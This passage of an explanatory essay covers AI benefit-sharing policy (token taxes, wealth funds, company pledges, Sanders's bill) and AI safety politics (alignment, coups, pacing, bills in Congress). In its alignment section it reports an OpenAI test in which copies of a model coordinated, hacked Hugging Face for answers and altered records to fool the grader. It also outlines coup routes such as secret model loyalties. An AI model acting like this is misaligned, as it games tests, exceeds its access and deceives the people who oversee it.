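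Governments could instead tax AI directly. A "token tax" would apply to the use of AI models, which process text in small units called tokens. Growiec and colleagues think it could reduce inequality at first, even more than a general tax on capital would, because so few people own AI companies. In their model, the tax eventually raises almost nothing because AI software becomes so plentiful that it earns only a tiny share of income. AI companies could also avoid the tax by selling AI cheaply and taking their profits elsewhere. A tax on chips, robots and other physical capital would still have income to tax, since these become the scarce inputs to production. Nearly half of the economists in the survey opposed a tax on computing power.

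Any tax on capital may slow growth. Nicastro (2026), in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, cites research from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that links higher corporate taxes to less research spending and fewer patents. Small changes in investment matter most when growth is fast. In the simple model where machines replace all workers, an economy that saves half its output grows by 30 percent a year. If a tax led people to save only 40 percent, growth would fall to 23 percent, and after ten years output would be about 8 times its starting level instead of 14.

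That would be an enormous loss, but people who owned nothing would still be far better off with a fair share of the smaller economy than with no share of the larger one. The government could also limit the loss by investing some of the tax revenue. Nicastro's objection is stronger if AI brings only modest gains, because workers would still depend on the equipment that investors buy, and a heavy capital tax could lower the wages of the people it was supposed to help.

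*A free market solution to AI benefit sharing*, by elsiejang1, suggests a way to spread the gains without redistribution. Central banks would keep total spending on a steady path and let prices fall as AI makes goods cheaper to produce. People with steady incomes could then buy more each year, but people who had lost their incomes would still need help.

### Proposals from OpenAI, Anthropic and Congress

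In April 2026, OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of ideas the company called "intentionally early and exploratory". According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, the document proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. It also supports higher taxes on the capital gains of the rich, taxes on lasting profits from AI, and "taxes related to automated labor". Employers would test a four-day week at full pay and keep it if people got as much done.

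OpenAI left the most important detail, who would pay for the fund, to politicians and AI companies. If the government borrowed money to buy shares at market prices, the public would gain only the returns above the interest. If companies gave up shares for nothing, the fund would move existing wealth from the companies' owners to the public.

Nicastro doubts that governments can manage so much money, citing the $1.48 trillion that state and local pension plans owe. Those debts arose largely because politicians promised fixed pensions without setting aside enough to pay for them. A fund that paid out only a share of what it earned could not build up debts this way, but it could still invest badly, or politicians could use it to reward their friends.

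In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a more drastic plan, a bill that would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in their own stock (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). An independent commission would manage the resulting fund and could block company decisions that harmed the public. The fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion (McNeal, *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, 2026). A first yearly payout of 5 percent would give each American about $1,000. The plan also includes money for housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). Congress has not passed the bill.

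The payout would total about $350 billion a year, a little over 1 percent of US output, because the bill covers only a few companies. It would rise if those companies came to earn much of the nation's income, but a large part of the profits might go instead to chipmakers, energy suppliers or robot manufacturers that the bill did not cover. Unlike a yearly tax, a one-time tax on existing shares does not reduce the return on new investment. That advantage depends on investors believing that Congress would never repeat the tax, which would be hard to believe after it had seized half of several companies.

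Anthropic argues in *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) that the central challenge is to share the gains widely, not to stimulate growth. In *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026), the company commits 5 percent of its shares to a new fund, if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a set baseline. The fund could give to charities or directly pay particular groups, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* reports that about 20 percent of Anthropic's shares will serve public purposes, including the founders' pledges and a scheme to match employees' donations. Elon Musk replied that the company should give the shares directly to the public. Mint's *Safety net cue* reports that he intends to give every American child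 one share in SpaceX.

A 5 percent stake in Anthropic is worth $50 billion for each $1 trillion of the company's value, enough for a single payment of about $150 to every American. The stake could also grow as the company does, following the same logic as a public stake that pays most when AI earns most. If the board made every addition, and each 50 percent rise in value was measured from the previous one, a tenfold rise would bring the fund to 15 percent. But Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so nobody outside the company has a right to the money.

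A "windfall clause" would make such pledges more binding. A company promises to donate a large part of any profits above a very high threshold. It might, for example, promise half of its profits above 1 percent of world output, now roughly $1.2 trillion. If it earned $2.2 trillion, it would owe $500 billion, or about $60 for each person in the world. Signing costs companies little today because they may never earn so much. But a company that later did would have a strong motive to escape the promise, and rivals that had never signed would owe nothing.

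### Capital flight and dependence on the state

Companies can avoid many capital taxes by moving abroad, but a government that owns shares in them is less exposed to this problem. A wealth fund that holds a fifth of a company receives a fifth of its dividends wherever the company goes. Companies might still move before a law forced them to hand over shares. Garman proposes basing each company's contribution on its sales in the country, so that a company could avoid contributing only by giving up its customers there. This would work best for countries with large markets.

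People who lived on public payments would also depend on the state's continued goodwill. Trammell and Ho answer that rich countries already support many people whose work employers do not value highly, including the disabled and the elderly. The elderly are a doubtful comparison, because they vote in large numbers and most workers hope to receive a pension themselves one day. After full automation, taxpayers who owned the machines would not expect to need a UBI. Still, pensions show that transfers can last for generations once people regard them as a right.

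Universal basic capital reduces this dependence without removing it, since shares are only as secure as the courts that protect property. Trammell and Ho therefore discuss an extreme version in which citizens could switch off machines they owned, much as workers can go on strike. They accept that this might sound cartoonish and could be very dangerous if done badly. For example, a single angry or blackmailed owner might shut down part of a power grid. A more practical safeguard would be to spread voting shares widely and require large majorities to change the rules.

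### Choosing policies before the outcome is clear

Governments have to choose policies before they know how capable AI will become. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), an essay for Google DeepMind's new DeepMind Institute, evaluates eleven policies by four criteria: whether they give people agency and democratic power, whether they protect welfare and make society more resilient, how feasible they are, and whether they would last across different scenarios. The institute's essays do not represent Google's official view (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

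The criteria often conflict. Retraining is feasible because governments already do it, but it would no longer work if most jobs disappeared. Universal basic capital gives people more power than a UBI does, but it is harder to set up. The table compares the main policies using similar criteria.

| Policy | If gains are modest | If most income goes to capital | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining and wage insurance | Helps people who lose jobs | Of little use | Needs jobs for people to move to |
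| Negative income tax | Reaches low earners at moderate cost | Works if it grows with capital income | Future governments can cut it |
| Universal basic income | Expensive for what it achieves | Affordable | Future governments can cut it |
| Public wealth fund | Pays a small dividend | Pays a large one | Politicians can divert the money |
| Universal basic capital | Pays a small dividend | Pays a large one | Difficult to set up |
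| Tax on AI use | Raises a little money | Raises less and less | Companies can avoid it |
| Company pledges | Worth very little | Could be worth a lot | Recipients have no control |

A Google DeepMind paper, also titled *Economic Policy for AGI*, uses an automated multi-agent system to assess 24 policies. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. A negative income tax is a sensible starting point because it automatically pays people more as their earnings fall. But on its own it would leave ownership as concentrated as before, and the people who paid for it would have the money and the motive to weaken it.

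Governments could also set up a wealth fund that starts small and owns shares in AI companies. Buying a stake is cheaper and politically easier while those companies are worth less and workers still have bargaining power. If the gains from AI turn out to be modest, the country will still own a portfolio of shares. If they are very large, the fund can pay out at once, without waiting for a parliament to pass new taxes over the objections of very rich companies.

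### Countries that own little AI

Sanders's bill would pay Americans. OpenAI says in its paper that solutions must ultimately be global, but the paper focuses mostly on the United States. Most countries have no leading AI companies to tax or take shares from. The dividend formula excludes income that goes to foreign owners, so a country could use a great deal of AI and have almost nothing to share.

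Mint calculates that paying 1,000 rupees a month, roughly $11, to every Indian adult too poor to pay income tax would cost over 11 trillion rupees a year, or about 3 percent of India's output. It suggests instead giving citizens small portfolios of shares in state-owned enterprises and state-aided start-ups. These shares would protect people if income shifted from labour to capital in general, but not if it shifted from India to foreign AI companies.

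Norway's fund avoids that problem because it invests entirely abroad, including in American technology companies. A poor country would struggle to copy it. If a country with an output of $3,000 per person invested 1 percent of that output in foreign shares every year and earned 10 percent a year on them, it would have about $480 per person after ten years. Paying out 5 percent of the fund each year would give each person $24.

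Poor countries will need outside help to gain much from AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* describes three ways to provide it: sharing resources such as computing power and data, widening access to AI systems, or transferring part of the money that AI earns. Widening access is probably the quickest. A free AI tutor or medical adviser could be useful in any village with a phone signal, but the village would depend on a foreign company that could raise its prices or withdraw the service. Sharing computing power would let countries build their own systems, but someone could also use it to build systems that endanger the rest of the world.

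Giving money raises fewer security concerns, and donors would not need to give a large share of their income. One percent of world output is about $1.2 trillion a year, enough to give the poorest billion people $1,200 each. If world output rose tenfold, the same share would give them $12,000 each, about six times sub-Saharan Africa's present output per head. The United States and other rich countries may agree to this partly because help with AI can win them allies. But for decades, rich countries' official aid has stayed at around a third of 1 percent of their income, less than half the target that the United Nations set in 1970.

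## Political and safety conditions for a golden age

AI can bring a golden age only if it does what people intend, no small group uses it to seize power, the major states stay at peace, and institutions have time to adapt. Economic forecasts usually assume all four conditions. Modest gains depend less on politics, but a big enough war or AI disaster would end them too.

### AI systems that do what people intend

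Developers train an AI system by rewarding certain behaviour, but the system can score well in training without acquiring the goals they had in mind. Researchers call the task of making AI reliably do what people intend "alignment".

Badly aligned systems that ran laboratories, weapons and power grids could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Even without a catastrophe, a golden age would be unlikely, because having to check unreliable AI's work would hold back growth. Modest gains require much less reliability, because companies could limit unreliable AI to tasks that people can easily check.

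AI could pose catastrophic risks long before a golden age, while its benefits are still modest. Jones argues that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, because an attacker has to disrupt only one essential task, for example by hacking the financial system.

In July 2026, OpenAI tested an unreleased model's ability to exploit flaws in software. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that copies of the model found a way to communicate and together hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for some of the test's answers. They then altered the records of their actions to fool the automated grader. The test involved hacking, but not attacking a real company or falsifying records. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had been able to use a shared message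 board for months during training, and that the company noticed only after the attack.

Supervision is also getting harder. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that it is getting harder to understand why models act as they do. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release.

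Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks "very small", though in 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at one in four. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence.

Alignment might not be enough to keep people in control. OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in November 2026 that a perfectly aligned AI could still be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Some people in the industry accept this and expect to hand important decisions over to AI, a position that critics call "handoverism". Boaz Barak, who co-wrote *Five Worlds of AI*, wants people to keep control by using well-aligned AI systems to watch the others. In *Being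 Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz replies that Barak's plan amounts to improving today's methods bit by bit and hoping for the best. The only good alternative he sees is not building superintelligence.

### AI-enabled coups

Someone who wants to seize power needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. AI could do much of these people's work, and it would not refuse unless someone had designed it to.

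In a 2025 report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey one person. Insiders at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which the models might pass on to the successors they help to build. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and persuasion. All three require somebody to plan them, whereas citizens could gradually lose influence without anyone planning it.

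A dictator with a robot army might still make people rich and healthy. China's one-party state has overseen one of the fastest rises in living standards in history. But Chinese leaders have needed a skilled and productive population, and a ruler with AGI would not. A golden age under such a ruler would never be secure, because people would depend entirely on the ruler's goodwill, and AI could help the regime far outlast any human dictator. Many kinds of government can deliver modest gains, as long as rulers still need workers and taxpayers.

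No AI-enabled coup had happened by December 2026, but access to the best AI was becoming more concentrated. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, says Anthropic and OpenAI have a "duopoly" on the most advanced models, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). If the companies withhold their strongest models because they are too dangerous to release, they protect the public from criminals but leave a few people with abilities that nobody else has. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* notes that people who worry most about misuse tend to accept more concentrated power, while those who fear permanent mistakes prefer to spread it.

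Outside evaluators could help with both problems if they worked inside the companies and had nearly the same access as employees. They could look for secret loyalties as well as ordinary safety failures. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, but no federal law requires it to, and an evaluator a company can dismiss is a weak safeguard against its leaders.

### Peace and Drexler's case for cooperation

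A nuclear war between the United States and China would rule out a golden age. Even a smaller war over Taiwan could cut off most of the world's supply of advanced chips. Modest gains are still possible after some very destructive wars. Income per head in West Germany and Japan had passed its 1938 level by the mid-1950s, though the Second World War had killed tens of millions of people.

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that AI could make war less attractive. He calls a future "Paretotopian" if almost everyone would be better off in it than today and almost nobody worse off. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), he asks what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. In a later essay with the same title, he considers two rivals who each start with half of everything.

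Suppose each rival's welfare rises with the logarithm of its resources. They can share the new total equally, or one can try to take 90 percent. If a failed attempt leaves the aggressor with the resources it had at the start, trying is better for it than sharing only if its chance of success is greater than the welfare gain from sharing divided by the welfare gain from winning.

| Total resources | Gain from an equal share | Gain from taking 90 percent | Chance of success at which an attempt pays |
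|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times today's | 0.41 | 0.99 | 41 percent |
| 10 times today's | 2.30 | 2.89 | 80 percent |
| 1,000 times today's | 6.91 | 7.50 | 92 percent |

Taking 90 percent instead of half adds 0.59 in every row, but an aggressor with more resources has more to lose by fighting. If a failed attempt also led to nuclear war, the aggressor would need an even higher chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile.

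Whether abundance discourages conflict depends largely on what the rivals want. If value rises in proportion to resources, as the linear moral views hold, trying to take 90 percent of a thousandfold increase is worthwhile at a 56 percent chance of success. If a government cares only about being ahead of its rival, abundance doesn't change its incentives. Drexler thinks great wealth would somewhat reduce rivalry over status, but he admits that the desire for power over others remains a problem. Rivals may also want something they cannot divide, such as a holy site.

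Defence must also take fewer resources than attack, or a state that shared fairly could lose its share later. Drexler asserts that a state can be secure even when others have far more resources, but leaves the details for another time. This is the weakest part of his argument, because AI could help attackers too. For example, it might make it easier to find the missile submarines that deter a surprise nuclear attack.

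The greatest danger may come before abundance arrives. *Mapping Positive Visions* asks what would prevent a "last scramble" for position while AI is advancing fast and no agreement has been settled. Drexler's calculation assumes that each side can count on half if it cooperates. A government that expects its rival to build superintelligence first and keep everything has much less to lose by sabotaging data centres or starting a war. The prospect of abundance then adds to the danger, because it makes the prize for winning larger.

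Amodei's proposed "entente" of democracies shows how hard this is to avoid. The Chinese government could see the entente's pursuit of military superiority as the attempt to take 90 percent, and the entente's offer to share AI's benefits is only a promise. But if democracies did not try to lead, an authoritarian state might, and it might promise to share less of the benefits.

In late 2026, the United States and China were competing over AI while also cooperating on it. They had agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also supports three bills to tighten controls on exports of American technology such as AI chips, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but the two countries would still have to work out how to share superintelligence.

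### Time for institutions to adapt

The early Industrial Revolution suggests that workers can wait decades for their share of growth. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in 2009 that British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

Allen's explanation for the lag is mainly economic. New machines raised profits, but owners took decades to save and invest enough to raise wages. Other historians put more weight on institutions. Trade unions were illegal until 1824, and most working men could not vote until 1867 or later. The size of the lag is uncertain, because Gregory Clark's wage figures show faster growth than Allen's. But on Allen's figures, the gains eventually reached workers, at a time when industry still needed their labor.

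Growth spread much faster from 1945 to 1973. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning American think tank, calculates that US productivity rose by 97 percent between 1948 and 1973, and the hourly pay of typical workers by 91 percent. Income per head grew by about 4 percent a year in Western Europe and 8 percent in Japan. Average income in Japan rose almost sixfold in 23 years, so the country had a golden age, at least in income, without explosive growth.

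Economists disagree about why so many people gained:

- Frank Levy and Peter Temin credit American institutions, including strong unions, high taxes on top incomes and a rising minimum wage. In 1950, for example, General Motors agreed to raise wages in line with productivity and prices.
- Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz emphasise education. The number of educated workers grew faster than demand for them, which kept pay gaps small.
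- Much of the growth in Europe and Japan came from rebuilding after the war and copying American technology.

Catching up best explains why Japan grew three times as fast as the United States, and institutions and education best explain why ordinary workers shared in the growth. All three explanations involve employers who needed workers, so AGI could make the post-war bargain hard to repeat.

It could also leave much less time to find a new one. At 15 percent growth a year, output would rise by 46 percent in under three years, an increase that took 60 years in Allen's Britain. A parliament might pass one major law in those three years. Modest gains largely meet this condition by definition, since work and politics stay recognisable, but even slow growth can ruin particular towns and trades.

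American law is already far behind AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares lawmakers to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In four years, AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Tam reports in *United States* that California has required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026, but New York's law takes effect only in January 2027, and Illinois will not require annual independent audits until 2028.

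### Jones on growth and extinction

Slowing down would give people more time to meet all four conditions, but it would also delay the benefits. Charles Jones modelled this trade-off in 2024. In the simplest version, AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* but brings a chance *δ* of human extinction each year. Society can stop using AI at any time, and the growth and the risk then both end. It should continue until

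*v* = *g*/*δ*,

where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. As people grow richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and extra consumption matters less to them.

In the United States, *v* is roughly 6. If AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, people should stop when *v* reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value.

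| Value of each doubling of consumption | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the doubling before | 40 | 55 times | 33 percent |
| Half of the doubling before | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4 percent |
| A quarter of the doubling before | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2 percent |

If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, as is usually assumed, people should accept a one in three chance of extinction. If each doubling of consumption adds half as much wellbeing as the last, they should accept only a 4 percent chance and stop well short of a golden age. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, *g*/*δ* is 5 and they should never start. The model is too sensitive to its assumptions to determine what risk is acceptable, but it does show that higher consumption alone is a weak reason to risk extinction.

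Longer lives are a stronger reason to accept risk from AI than greater wealth is. An extra year of healthy life stays valuable even to people who can already buy everything they want, and Jones found that the acceptable risk rises greatly if AI also lowers death rates.

### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes the argument from longer lives much further. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves radically.

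The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, the average would be about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately with a risk *x* of killing everyone would raise life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97 percent. This is the break-even point for a choice between launching now and never launching, so it is not the risk Bostrom recommends. It also depends on an extreme medical success. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the break-even risk would be 33 percent.

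People could also wait while researchers made AI safer. Let *m* be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk from AI. Ignoring some smaller effects, people who wanted the best chance of surviving to enjoy a successful launch should wait until the risk falls to

*m*/(*r* + *m*).

With 40 years of life left, *m* is 2.5 percent. If safety research cuts the risk by a fifth each year, the best time to launch under the formula is when the risk has fallen to about 10 percent. Starting from a 50 percent risk, that would take about seven years.

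Bostrom's fuller models include people's preference for earlier benefits and their reluctance to gamble with their lives. In most of these models, the best delay is still under ten years. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. He therefore often favours developing AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. The pause could be shortened if the system kept passing safety tests and lengthened if it failed them.

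It makes sense for researchers to pause just as AGI becomes possible, but politicians would probably find a pause hardest to arrange then, because a lead of a few months would be most valuable. A pause could therefore set off the scramble that must be avoided for Drexler's argument to hold. Bostrom warns that a badly organised pause could do more harm than good.

His conclusion also applies to some people more than others. Old, ill and poor people have less to lose from an early launch than young people with good lives. If medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence, far fewer people would die during the wait. Bostrom suggests that people who expected ageing to slow by 90 percent within five years might reasonably wait 50 years.

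### Future generations

Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are alive now. If future people count too, delay matters much less, because they can still be born after a later launch but not after extinction. In a 2003 essay, he calculated that, for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

The waiting formula shows the difference when *m* is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes instead of each person's risk of death. The last column of the table assumes this risk is 0.1 percent a year and, as before, that safety research cuts the risk from AI by a fifth each year.

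| Risk from AI today | Wait if only living people count | Wait if humanity's survival counts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | None | 11 years |
| 20 percent | 3 years | 17 years |
| 50 percent | 7 years | 21 years |

At launch, the risk is 10 percent in the last two cases of the middle column and about 0.4 percent throughout the last column. If safety research slowed over time, as Bostrom expects, a patient society might wait much longer.

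People do not have to be utilitarians to prefer the longer wait. Critics commenting on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* point out that people now alive care about their children and the survival of the world, not only their own lifespans. One worries that others will quote the calculation as an argument for speed, although it leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replies that he wants to find out what the paper's narrow viewpoint implies and does not endorse it as the whole truth. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström considers arguments for faster AI development abhorrent in present circumstances.

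Nobody has asked the public to choose between these viewpoints, and the people who decide may accept more risk than either would justify. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier analysis, found that humanity could rationally accept even a risk of a few percent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher one. It concludes that better safety techniques might not always make the world safer, because a reckless developer could respond by launching sooner.

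### Proposals to pace AI development

"Pacing" means choosing how fast AI advances instead of stopping it altogether. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks governments will probably try it soon, but complains that nobody knows exactly what it means.

Amodei made one of the more detailed proposals in a November 2026 essay. US law would require companies to assess the risks of advanced models, let outsiders test and audit them, and accept permanent evaluators inside the company. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one, and meet safety thresholds before going further. The government could block dangerous training or releases. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Altman and Brockman propose shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become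 relative to people.

The waiting period would delay superintelligence only briefly. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers could keep using the previous AI, which was only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His other proposals might add some delay, but on these figures the waiting period alone would add much less than a year.

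Lifland thinks AI development needs to slow down for many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might get ahead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models. If American companies delayed their releases, their Chinese rivals would have less to copy. The United States could probably slow down by months without losing its lead, but a slowdown of many years would almost certainly require an agreement with China.

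### Bills in Congress and "regulatory capture"

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills on the most advanced AI that members of Congress had proposed by early December 2026. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main requirement | Limits on the speed of progress |
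|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | None |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release | None |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards, and liability for models' unintended harm to others | The regulator could cap the growth of capabilities or of the inputs to development |

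The SAFE AI Act comes closest to pacing, and its rules on human oversight could in effect ban fully automated AI research. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban superintelligence permanently. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Casar rejects Amodei's plan as too weak.

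Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. He argues that Anthropic can easily afford audits and evaluators that a start-up with many small models cannot. He also argues that if Anthropic and OpenAI find their models frightening, they can slow down without anyone's permission. The American Conservative adds that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, gets part of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president.

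Companies would benefit from choosing their own inspectors, which is a good reason for the government to appoint and pay the inspectors instead. Congress could also reduce the burden on start-ups by applying the strictest rules only to the largest developers. The original FRONTIER Act tied companies' duties to their revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This approach would leave a gap, because a small model that anyone can download and modify may also be dangerous. Sacks suggests that the companies simply slow down, which would work for weeks but probably not for years. Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, so one that waited much longer would fall behind rivals that might be less careful.

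In September, the heads of the largest AI companies signed an agreement with President Trump that relies mostly on voluntary measures, including internal and external safety audits. Trump has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each house, or 290 and 67 votes if every member votes. Unless Trump changes his mind, a binding law will need the support of dozens of Republicans, and only one has so far backed any of the three bills.
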